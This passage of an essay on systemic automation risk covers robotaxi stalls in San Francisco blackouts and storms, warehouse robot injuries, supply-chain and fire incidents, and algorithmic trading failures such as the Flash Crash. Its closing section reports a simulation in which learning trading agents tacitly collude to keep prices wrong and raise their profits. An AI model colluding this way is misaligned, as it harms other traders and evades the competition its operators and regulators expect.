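Waymo maintains that its cars handled the great majority of dark signals correctly, and it has good grounds for claiming that they can cope with a broken traffic light. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Not all of the 1,593 stops were at dark signals, and even if they had been, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings. But success per crossing is a poor measure of the effect on the city's traffic, because a car stuck in a junction blocks it for everyone, including other Waymos that would have crossed without requesting help.

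The company had added two technical remedies by the time of the filing. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they ask for help less often. Marking regions probably helps more than a large increase in staff would. In the queue example, halving the requests from 30 to 15 a minute would bring them below the 20 that staff can answer, and no queue would form. The alert matters because the queue grows with time, and on 20 December Waymo took about 55 minutes from the surge to suspend its service.

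Waymo has also given its hotline dispatchers more training, and it employs incident managers around the clock. It told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules should address. The city's supervisors were less satisfied, and at the March hearing they asked the company how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car and when it would have more capacity. Waymo's representatives declined to answer, although the company had published its worldwide staffing and fleet size two weeks earlier.

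These remedies should make another blackout much less disruptive, but most of them apply only to dark traffic lights, and cars can get stuck for other reasons.

### The Fourth of July

On the evening of 4 July 2026, crowds gathered in the north of San Francisco to watch fireworks from the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge was closed to traffic, and afterwards everybody tried to leave at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymos were stranded in and around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Some ran out of power and needed a tow. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that one resident spent two hours in the traffic, and that people got out of their cars to shout at the empty Waymos.

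Waymo said "extreme traffic congestion" had disrupted "several" of its vehicles. The congestion was real and delayed human drivers too, but many people nearby also lost mobile phone service. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who proposed a broader definition of safety with Widen, told ABC7 that a car without a connection can't get help and stays stuck. He added that a company with only a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once even if the network kept working. His explanation is plausible, but neither he nor Waymo has shown that lost connections caused these cars to stop.

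The flat batteries are a clearer example of failed support. A robotaxi that spends hours in a jam cannot reach its depot to charge, and when its battery runs out, the tow truck has to come through the same jam. Being able to recognise a blackout would not have helped. But the fireworks were scheduled, so Waymo could have foreseen the crowd. It could have kept most of its cars out of the Presidio that evening, or sent them in fully charged.

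### The November storms

By November 2026 Waymo was acting earlier. It had already reduced its fleet because of the forecast when heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m. that day, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several robotaxis still caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

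One of them was on Oak Street, where water was spouting out of manholes and had flooded two lanes. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reports that the car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still usable. An engineer would want a single car to stop there, especially after an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in April. As with the dark traffic lights, the caution that protected the car made things worse for the people behind it.

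On Sunday 22 November, Mayor Daniel Lurie announced that Waymo had agreed to pause service again, this time ahead of heavy rain and king tides, the highest tides of the year (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). The pause was to begin at 4 a.m. on Monday. Waymo said it had made the decision "proactively", and the mayor thanked the company.

An early pause is the surest way to prevent a repeat of what happened during the blackout, because a car parked in a depot can't block an ambulance, but it also means nobody can ride in the car. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) quotes the mayor advising residents, in the same message, to use Monday for errands and holiday travel if they could. The storm was due on Tuesday, and the tides would peak on Tuesday and Wednesday. The robotaxis were therefore unavailable on Monday,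 the day the city most wanted people to travel.

### Depending on a service that stops in emergencies

When officials ask people to stay off the roads in a storm, a taxi company is probably right to withdraw its cars. But some people still have to travel, such as a nurse going to a night shift or a family whose street is flooding, and those without a car need somebody to drive them.

The loss is small while there are plenty of alternatives. *Regulating Robotaxis* (Smith and Wansley, 2026) reports that about 92% of American households have a motor vehicle, and San Francisco still has buses and human taxi drivers. Smith and Wansley worry that robotaxis may later put other kinds of transport out of business, mainly because a dominant company could then exploit its passengers. A city in that position would also have little to fall back on in an emergency. Smith and Wansley's proposed rules include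 requiring robotaxi companies to maintain a fleet large enough for emergencies.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of dependence. Suppose a city has 1,000 taxis, and a storm keeps 40% of human drivers at home while the robotaxi company withdraws every car.

| Robotaxis | Human taxi drivers | Taxis running in the storm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 500 | 500 | 300 |
| 900 | 100 | 60 |

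Human drivers each decide whether to go out in a storm, so some usually keep driving, whereas a robotaxi company can take its whole fleet off the road with one decision. If the human drivers have found other work by then, the city can't get them back the same day.

Having enough cars would not be sufficient on its own. In the bottom row, the city has 900 working robotaxis, but all of them are parked. A useful rule would also specify the emergencies in which the cars must keep driving, because each requires different capabilities. To evacuate a district during a power cut, for example, the fleet would need charged batteries, a communication link that works without mains electricity, and cars that can cross junctions without working traffic lights or outside help. If the cars cannot drive safely through floods, the city needs to keep buses and drivers in reserve, and it could ask the robotaxi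 company to help pay for them.

Smith says he and Wansley want emergency plans to cover sudden changes in driving conditions, lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews, roads blocked by robotaxis, and mass dependence on them. At least two of these, overwhelmed remote staff and blocked roads, occurred in the blackout. They want developers, regulators and especially local officials to draw up the plans together. Smith thinks local officials are often among the best informed people in the field and the least able to act on what they know. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee, since disbanded, similarly recommended that the government study how a loss of skills or labour would affect evacuations.

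In *Could Autonomous Vehicles Save Lives in Disasters?*, Boswell, a professor of planning in California, is more hopeful. He points to New Orleans, where over 1,400 people were killed, many because they had no transport. Automated cars could have collected them, and a dispatch system could have timed departures to suit each area's risk and the roads' capacity. Boswell accepts that relying on such a system could make a disaster worse if it failed, but still expects it to improve on what cities have now.

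The argument is strongest for hurricanes and other disasters that come with days of warning, because the cars could finish the work while the roads were dry and the power was on. It is weaker for an earthquake, which can cut power and phone service without notice. Even for a hurricane, the company would have to keep its cars running in the last hours before the storm, and in San Francisco in November, Waymo had stopped by that point.

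## When the work around the machine changes: evidence from logistics

The hypothetical robotaxi company assumed in writing that tow crews, police and replacement drivers would remain as available as they are today. This is an example of a broader assumption that the people and reserves around an automated role will carry on as before. Robotaxis are too new to test that assumption well. Warehouses offer better evidence, because Amazon began using robots in some of them in 2014 and researchers have several years of injury records to compare.

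### Fewer falls, more strains

In a traditional warehouse, a picker walks the aisles to collect the items customers have ordered. In many robotic warehouses, a robot carries a whole shelf to the picker, who stands at a workstation, finds the right item and puts it in a bin. The picker no longer has to walk the aisles or do much of the heavy lifting, but repeats a few movements for the whole shift.

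*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) compares injuries in robotic and traditional Amazon warehouses, using annual records from 141 sites between 2016 and 2020. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries, meaning those that made a worker miss days of work, such as broken bones. But they had 77% more non-severe injuries, which are mostly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems and often put a worker on lighter duties.

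The rise in injuries was largest in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those at robotic sites found the work less exhausting, but some reported having to pick two to three times as many items as colleagues elsewhere. Ravindran and colleagues attribute at least part of the extra injuries to this faster pace.

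Whether the robots made the work safer overall depends on how bad a minor injury is. Suppose a traditional warehouse has 26 severe and 33 minor injuries a year per 1,000 workers. Those were roughly the rates across Amazon's American operations in 2020, according to Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025), an analysis of federal data by a coalition of labour unions. Applying the percentages from the study gives:

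| Injuries per 1,000 workers | Severe | Minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional warehouse | 26 | 33 | 59 |
| Robotic warehouse | 16 | 58 | 74 |

The robotic warehouse has about 10 fewer severe injuries and 25 more minor ones, so it is safer only if a severe injury is, on average, more than two and a half times as bad as a minor one. That may well be true, but "minor" injuries can last a long time. In 2024 Amazon's workers spent 1.69 million days on restricted duties, or about 46 days for every injury that led to time off or lighter work.

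A component safety case for the robot would probably cover how it could crush or hit someone. Whoever writes it would have less reason to consider shoulder injuries in pickers the robot never touches.

### The argument over Amazon's injury rate

*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (December 2024) presents the results of an 18-month investigation of Amazon by the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), then chaired by Bernie Sanders. The staff reported that the injury rate in Amazon's warehouses was almost double that of other companies' warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023, and blamed the speed that Amazon requires. The company tracks how fast people work, and automated systems start disciplinary procedures against those who fall behind.

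An internal Amazon team called Project Soteria studied two policies from the start of the pandemic, when Amazon stopped disciplining slow workers and gave people more time off. It found a lower risk of injury under both and asked the company to keep them. Senior leaders refused, citing productivity and delivery times. Another team, Project Elderwand, worked out how many times a picker could repeat the same movements in a shift before the risk of a back injury rose. Amazon decided not to impose that limit.

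Amazon replied that if speed caused injuries, they should have increased as deliveries got faster. Instead, between 2019 and 2023, its American rate of recordable injuries (those needing more than first aid) fell by 28%, and its rate of injuries causing lost time fell by 75%. It attributed the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers. Its economists had judged Soteria's methods unsound, and it said that forced breaks had been ineffective in the Elderwand pilot. It also cited a case in Washington state, where a judge ruled after six weeks of testimony that the state regulator had not shown Amazon's pace of work to be hazardous.

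The ruling counts in Amazon's favour because the judge heard evidence from both sides, whereas the Senate staff relied heavily on workers who had chosen to come forward. But a regulator's failure to prove that the pace was dangerous does not show that it was safe. The falling injury rate is also weak evidence about the pace, because Amazon was redesigning workstations and changing much else in those years. Injuries might have fallen further if people had worked more slowly.

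The size of the improvement also depends on the starting year. Amazon measures from 2019, while the union coalition measures from 2020, when the relaxed pandemic rules may have held injuries down. The coalition finds that the total rate fell only from 6.6 to 6.0 per 100 workers by 2024. Within that total, lost-time injuries fell from 2.6 to 1.2, while injuries leading to light duty rose from 3.3 to 4.5. This resembles the pattern in the robotics study, but some of it may be a change in how Amazon handles injured workers. If a manager finds light work for somebody who would once have stayed at home, the injury moves from one category to the other. Both Amazon and its robots look best when measured by lost-time injuries, and *Safety and Wages at Amazon* (Mandel, 2024) uses that measure to defend the company.

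The newest figures, for 2025, are more encouraging. The recordable injury rate in Amazon's American warehouses fell by 16%, while the lost-time rate stayed flat, so the improvement came from a drop in less severe injuries, the kind that robots seem to make more common. Strains, sprains and similar disorders still account for more than half of the company's recordable injuries.

### Are the targets to blame?

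A defender of the robots could argue that managers cause the injuries by setting harsh targets. Project Soteria found that injury risk fell when Amazon relaxed the pressure on workers, which supports this argument if its disputed results are right. Company records obtained by the news organisation Reveal also support it. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon's 'Safe' New Robot Won't Fix Its Worker Injury Problem* interprets these records as a sign that robots led managers to raise quotas.

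The best test comes from a different company, an American retailer. For *Unfulfilled*, Kowalski (2025) surveyed 1,506 workers in 16 of its warehouses. Some sites used robots, some used conveyor belts, and some used carts pulled by hand. Neither the retailer's output standards nor actual output differed significantly among the three types of site. Workers at the robotic sites reported about the same physical demands as those at the cart sites. So robots do not have to make warehouse work faster, and without a faster pace they may not make it harder on the body.

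The survey measured how demanding people found their work, though, not how often they got hurt. It also found problems that Amazon's targets can't explain. Workers at the robotic sites had less control over their work, less variety and less support from colleagues than those at the cart sites. The type of robot also mattered. People who stood at a fixed station while robots brought them shelves reported higher physical demands than people who moved around the building with a robot, although both groups worked for the same retailer.

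Targets probably explain much of the increase in minor injuries at Amazon, but managers chose those targets after robots had made them achievable. A picker who has to walk between shelves can't pick three times as fast, however strict the manager is. This is a clear example of reorganisation risk, because the robot can work exactly as specified while the people around it get hurt more often. The explanation matters mostly for the remedy, since a company can lower a target without removing any robots. Laws and unions may influence that choice. Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* describes European research in which the safety benefit of robots depended on such protections.

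### Bainbridge's ironies

Automation can also leave people less able to do the job when the machine stops. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* how this happens in industrial plants, where an operator watches an automatic process and takes over if it goes wrong.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, usually including emergencies. Taking over in an emergency requires more skill than normal operation, because something has already failed and the usual actions may not work. But the operator now has less practice. An out-of-practice operator who could once bring a process smoothly to a new level overshoots, corrects and overshoots again.

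The operator also knows less about what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Somebody who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. They may not notice that they are needed, since experiments had shown that after about half an hour people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens.

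These problems can stay hidden for years. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, so they still have the skills, but their successors never acquire them. More reliable automation makes this worse, because operators get fewer chances to practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift, or training them on a simulator, though a simulator can't cover faults nobody has thought of. Operators at one plant were already switching the process to manual at night when no managers were there to stop them.

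Bainbridge argues from earlier studies of operators and does not measure how many accidents lost skills have caused. Warehouse pickers do not supervise a chemical process, but they can still lose a skill that matters in a breakdown, which is knowing where things are. At Kowalski's retailer, pickers could start working with robots after an hour's instruction, whereas the older methods took several weeks to learn. The short training is useful when a company needs extra staff for the holidays, but once the experienced pickers have left, there may be nobody who can quickly find the goods without the robots.

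### A food distributor without its computers

Spare stock is another reserve that automation tends to reduce. If software tracks a shop's sales and reorders every day, the shop doesn't need a full back room, which ties up money and lets food go to waste. But the shop then depends on each delivery arriving. If ordering fails, a shop with one day's stock has only a day to find another supplier, instead of the week it would have with a week's stock.

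In June 2025 hackers broke into the systems of United Natural Foods (UNFI), an American wholesaler. UNFI supplies about 250,000 products from 53 distribution centres and warehouses and is the main distributor for Whole Foods supermarkets, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Cyberattack Disrupts Operations at United Natural Foods* (2025). The timeline below combines statements by UNFI (2025) with press reports, mainly from Claims Journal (2025).

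| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 June | UNFI notices unusual activity on its network. |
| 6 June | By evening it has decided to shut down the whole network. The systems for ordering, selecting and shipping goods go down nationwide. |
| 9 June | At a Whole Foods in Manhattan, the shelves for ice cream, white bread and yogurt are empty. |
| 11 June | UNFI begins to bring ordering and receiving back. |
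| 13 June | Most distribution centres are shipping and receiving again, with manual workarounds where necessary. |
| 26 June | Electronic ordering and invoicing are working again. |
| 16 July | The chief executive announces that operations are back to normal. |

Manual work replaced some of what the computers had done. UNFI kept supplying customers where it could, and most of its centres were moving goods again within a week of the shutdown, although it could not yet accept electronic orders. Its statements do not give the share of normal volume that people handled by hand. The manual work was clearly not enough, because UNFI later reported lower sales and higher costs, according to Grocery Dive. Some employees may not have had a chance to help, since INCIBE's *Cyberattack paralyzes distribution of United Natural Foods food products* mentions social media users who said the company was cancelling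 shifts.

The empty shelves are weaker evidence than they seem that shops kept little stock in reserve. Bread and yogurt spoil, so no shop keeps much of either, however it orders them. Ice cream lasts for months, so a shop that ran out of it three days after the shutdown probably had little in reserve.

The harm was mostly financial, and UNFI expected its insurance to cover the costs adequately, Cybersecurity Dive reports. UNFI itself switched off the network to contain the attack, so this was not an ordinary malfunction. But all of its distribution centres depended on that network, so the shutdown became a common-cause failure for stores across the country. The episode doesn't show how well an older, less automated UNFI would have coped. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware had already shut down much of the shipping company Maersk in a similar way.

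### Rarer outages, slower recovery

A small example with invented numbers shows how a more reliable system can cause more disruption. A warehouse makes 1,000 deliveries a day. Its old ordering system fails six times a year, and its new one fails twice. Either system takes two days to repair, and afterwards the warehouse can make 1,100 deliveries a day until it has caught up.

What changes is the fallback. With the old system, staff often worked by hand and could make 70% of the deliveries during an outage. With the new one, the experienced staff have left, and those who remain can make only 20%. For each outage:

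Backlog after the repair = 1,000 × share that staff cannot deliver × 2 days

Total delay = ½ × backlog × days until the backlog is gone

The ½ is there because the backlog rises steadily from zero and then falls steadily back to zero, so its average is half its peak. The delay is measured in delivery-days, and one delivery arriving one day late counts as one delivery-day.

| | Old system | New system |
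|---|---|---|
| Outages a year | 6 | 2 |
| Share of deliveries that staff can make by hand | 70% | 20% |
| Backlog after the repair | 600 | 1,600 |
| Days from the failure until the backlog is gone | 8 | 18 |
| Delay per outage, in delivery-days | 2,400 | 14,400 |
| Delay per year, in delivery-days | 14,400 | 28,800 |

Total delay has doubled, even though the new system is down for four days a year instead of twelve and its supplier can truthfully advertise a large improvement. Each outage causes six times as much delay because the backlog is larger and takes longer to clear. The new system would have to fail less than once a year to cause less total delay than the old one.

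Spare stock also matters here. If the warehouse fills orders in sequence, the most delayed delivery arrives about 0.6 days late with the old system and 1.6 days late with the new one. A shop with one day's spare stock would therefore get through outages under the old system but run out under the new one.

To put numbers on Bainbridge's point about training, suppose the company keeps the new software but trains its staff and holds regular drills, so that they can make half the deliveries by hand. The backlog after an outage is then 1,000 deliveries, recovery takes 12 days, and the two outages a year cause a total delay of 12,000 delivery-days. That is less than with the old system, so the company benefits from the more reliable software as long as it pays for practice that seems unnecessary on most days.

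### Two fires at Ocado

A reserve can also be part of a building. The British online grocer Ocado uses robots that run along the top of a large grid and pick goods from the storage below. Its warehouse in Andover, in southern England, had two of these grids, each about 120 by 80 metres and 6 metres high. In a traditional warehouse, the aisles for forklift trucks also separate the racks. Ocado's robots work from above and don't need aisles, so the grids had none, and they weren't designed for people to enter.

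In February 2019, an Ocado robot caught fire while charging. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) reconstructs the events with the help of Ocado's security cameras. An electrical arc started the fire at 1:41 a.m. The automatic detection system missed it, and an engineer saw the flames at 2:15. Staff tried to put out the fire themselves. The sprinklers came on at 2:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. They called the fire service about an hour after the fire started.

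By then the fire was deep inside densely packed goods, where firefighters could not reach it. Crews from seven fire services fought it for four days, residents had to leave their homes, and the building was a total loss. Ocado put the cost at £100 million and planned to cut 400 jobs, according to the BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*.

The robot and the detection system were faulty, and people made mistakes, so this was not purely reorganisation risk. The fire authority also had a reason to stress the five minutes without sprinklers, because it was using the case to defend its policy of promoting them. But the layout helps explain why a fault in one robot could destroy a whole warehouse. In the terms used for total harm, the severity of a fire (s) had risen, even if fires were no more frequent. An engineer who compared how often robots and forklift trucks catch fire would have missed this,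 because that comparison leaves out the aisles.

A second fire shows that a dense grid need not lead to such a loss. On 16 July 2021 three robots collided at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire. The sprinklers worked, and about 800 staff left the building before the fire brigade arrived. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) puts the damage at less than 1% of the grid and gives much of the credit to measures the company introduced after a 2019 safety review. That is Ocado's own account, but the site was operating again within two days, which supports it. The fire was still hard to fight. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) describes it as "very deep seated" and records that about 100 firefighters took more than 13 hours to bring it under control.

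## When automated traders react to each other

The last of the five assumptions is that automated parts interact no worse than the people they replaced. Robotaxis still share the road mostly with human drivers, so they offer little evidence about this. Financial markets offer much more, because computers there have traded largely with each other for about two decades and exchanges record every trade precisely.

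An order is an instruction to buy or sell. An exchange keeps unfilled orders in an order book, which lists how much traders are willing to buy or sell at each price. A market is liquid if people can trade quickly without moving the price much. Market makers supply liquidity by offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and they earn the difference, called the spread. Someone with a very large amount to sell usually uses an execution algorithm, a program that splits the order into small pieces and decides when to send each one.

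### What automation improved

Automated trading has made ordinary trading cheaper. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, studied a change at the New York Stock Exchange in 2003, when the exchange began to update its published prices automatically, which made trading by computer easier. The exchange introduced the change for a few stocks at a time, which helped separate the effect of automation from everything else happening in the market. Spreads on large stocks narrowed as algorithmic trading increased, though the effect on small stocks was unclear. The study covered a period of generally rising prices and left open whether the benefit would hold in a turbulent market.

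Some of the fast traders' profit also comes at the expense of slower ones. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined trading in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and classed 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts normally made about 34% of the purchases from sellers whose orders were already waiting at the best price, but 58% just before that price rose. This fits a theory in which fast traders buy from slower ones who have not yet had time to raise their prices.

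An investor who trades on a normal day is probably better off than before. But a narrow average spread is weak evidence that anyone will be willing to buy on a day when many people want to sell.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index lost roughly 1,000 points in four and a half minutes (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*), and no economic news could explain the fall.

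The standard account comes from a joint report by the staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main seller, a fund manager that the press identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its execution algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

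| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The selling program starts in a market that is already nervous. Fast traders are among the first buyers and build up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2:41–2:44 | Fast traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce that holding. In the same minutes they trade nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of all volume. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but add only about 200 to their combined holding. |
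| 2:45:28 | Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. Prices steady and soon begin to rise. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back almost to where it was before the drop. |

The algorithm treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. But much of the volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010), an early version of the same study, called this "hot potato" trading. As volume rose, the algorithm sold faster, even though some of the contracts it had already sold had not yet reached buyers who wanted to keep them. The economist Donald Marron described this loop in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010).

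The trouble then spread to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then traded at $39.51 a minute later.

The size of the sale cannot be the whole explanation. The same seller had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, using both manual trading and algorithms that considered price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that time, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

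The fast traders behaved much as usual. Kirilenko and colleagues compared how their holdings moved with the price, second by second, on 6 May and on the three days before, and found no significant change in the relationship while prices were falling. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, whereas long-term investors were trying to sell about 34,000 more than other long-term investors wanted to buy. An engineer who had watched the fast traders' software on a quiet day could have predicted fairly well how it would behave in the crash, but would have had little reason to expect a crash.

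The fund manager could have restrained the selling algorithm without anyone's help by adding a limit on price or speed, and it was a mistake not to. A defender of component safety cases might therefore argue that the algorithm was simply badly designed. But the algorithm did what its specification required, and it needed a limit because of how other firms' computers would respond to its orders. A test against recorded prices from an ordinary day would have missed the danger, because recorded prices do not change in response to the algorithm's orders.

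### The dispute over causes

In 2015 the American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted that on the day of the crash his program kept up sell orders worth $170 million to over $200 million, or 20–29% of the sell side of the order book. The court found that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

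Aldrich and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They analysed the order book to the millisecond and found that large orders far from the current price, like most of his, had almost no effect on later prices. farmdoc daily, a site run by agricultural economists at the University of Illinois, reached a similar view because his strategy moved the price by about the smallest possible amount on most days. He had also cancelled the program's orders by 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall.

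His admission establishes that he broke the law and added to the imbalance, but not that prices would have held up without him. Aldrich and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out an indirect effect, for instance if other firms' algorithms were monitoring such imbalances and withdrew in response. Nobody outside those firms knows how the algorithms worked, and the day's trading can't be rerun.

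Researchers also disagree about how much the speed of the sale mattered. Kyle and Obizhaeva compared the price falls in several crashes with those their model predicts from the amount sold. The 2010 fall was somewhat larger than predicted, and they suggest that selling too quickly may have made it worse. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, point to a breakdown in cross-market arbitrage. When the E-mini becomes cheaper than the shares it tracks, traders normally buy it and sell the shares, which brings in buyers from other markets. If they stop, a seller has to rely on whoever is trading the E-mini at that moment.

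The program's pace supports the view that the presence of buyers mattered at least as much as the speed of selling. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, an average of 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next seven minutes, about twice as fast, while prices were rising. The market could absorb this faster selling once buyers had returned, although the earlier, slower selling had been dangerous while they were gone.

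### When reactions die out and when they grow

A toy model shows how the selling program's rule and the fast traders' habits combine. Only the 9% comes from the real event. Suppose that other people trade B = 10,000 contracts a minute regardless of what the program does. Each contract the program sells creates k contracts of volume, counting the first sale and each time a fast trader passes the contract on. If V is the volume in one minute, the volume in the next is:

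Next V = B + 0.09 × k × V

Whether volume settles depends on g = 0.09 × k, the number of extra contracts traded a minute later for each contract traded now. If g is below 1, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and volume settles at B ÷ (1 − g), but if g is above 1, each round is larger. With a 9% target, g reaches 1 when k is about 11.1.

| Minute | Program's sales if k = 5 (g = 0.45) | Program's sales if k = 15 (g = 1.35) |
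|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 2,115 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 3,755 |
| 4 | 1,569 | 5,970 |
| 5 | 1,606 | 8,959 |

With k = 5, sales level off at about 1,640 a minute and the program needs 47 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts. With k = 15, the same program finishes in the eighth minute. Its owner chooses the 9%, but k depends on other firms, and the owner cannot find it by testing the program alone.

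The number of similar programs matters too. If k = 7, one program gives g = 0.63 and the market stays stable. If a second seller uses the same rule at the same time, g doubles to 1.26 and volume keeps growing. Each seller could still show that its program had never caused trouble in years of trading without the other.

The owner can still make the program safer without knowing k exactly. Halving the target to 4.5% lowers g to 0.675 when k = 15, so the reactions die out. A fixed ceiling of 900 contracts a minute breaks the loop, because extra volume then no longer leads to extra selling.

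The model leaves out prices, which determine how much money people lose, and k would not stay constant for long. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014) supports the general mechanism, that hot-potato volume sped up the 9% program. This does not show that g was above 1 on 6 May. With g at 0.8, volume would still have settled at five times its initial level, which might have been enough to exhaust the buyers.

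### Knight Capital's faulty server

Automated trading can also go wrong for much simpler reasons. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of an error in its own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. The code reused a switch that had once activated a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one server, and nobody checked. When customers' orders reached that server, the switch started the old function. The function was meant to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the code that counted them and had never retested the function.

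The server turned 212 small orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't have. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the problem, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them.

Knight had installed the code in stages, a precaution that also limits shared faults in robotaxi fleets, but this helps only if someone checks each stage. A second technician comparing the eight servers would probably have found the mistake, and so would a test of the old function. An automatic limit on Knight's total holdings would have contained the loss.

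This was a component fault, and a good component safety case should have covered it. The server did not do what Knight intended, and the trouble ended when Knight stopped it. The Flash Crash, by contrast, involved no broken machine that could be switched off. Knight's error also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% and Knight's trades made up more than half the volume. Some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones, but Knight bore most of the loss.

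### Funds that owned the same shares

Computers can also harm one another over several days, without any unusual speed. In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in America suffered record losses. They were "quant" funds, which use statistical models to choose shares that they expect to do well and others that they expect to do badly. They buy the first group and sell borrowed shares from the second, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly affect them. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% of its value in a week, according to press reports collected by Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*

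Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses in a different market. Their selling pushed down the prices of the shares they owned, and buying back the shares they had borrowed and sold pushed those prices up. Other funds used similar models and held similar positions, so they lost money on both. Some of them then had to sell too, which caused further losses.

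Borrowing makes this chain much stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund has $100 million of its own money and $700 million of loans, and its lenders let it hold shares worth up to eight times its own money. If its $800 million of shares fall by 2%, it loses $16 million and has $84 million of its own money left. It may now hold only $672 million of shares, so it must sell $112 million, about 14% of what it owns. Funds with the same shares are probably selling too.

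Khandani and Lo tested their explanation by simulating portfolios based on five well-known ways of choosing shares, and found signs that funds had begun to sell in July. They also simulated a simple market-making strategy, which made money before and after that week but lost money during it. This suggests that market makers began to withdraw on 8 August, just when the funds needed somebody to trade with.

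The evidence is indirect, because hedge funds do not publish their positions, and Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses speculative. But these strategies recovered strongly on 10 August, which forced selling explains better than bad news about the companies. The episode resembles algorithmic monoculture, because a good model that each fund could sensibly use was dangerous for all of them to use together. It is weaker evidence about automation itself, because managers who chose the same shares by hand could have suffered the same losses.

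### Collusion without an agreement

Traders whose software learns from experience might also compete too little. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few traders have private information about what an asset is worth. If they compete, each trades heavily on that information, which moves the price towards the true value and leaves little profit. If they all trade less heavily, the price stays wrong for longer and each earns more.

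Each simulated trader used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that have earned the highest rewards. The traders could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, yet they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing.

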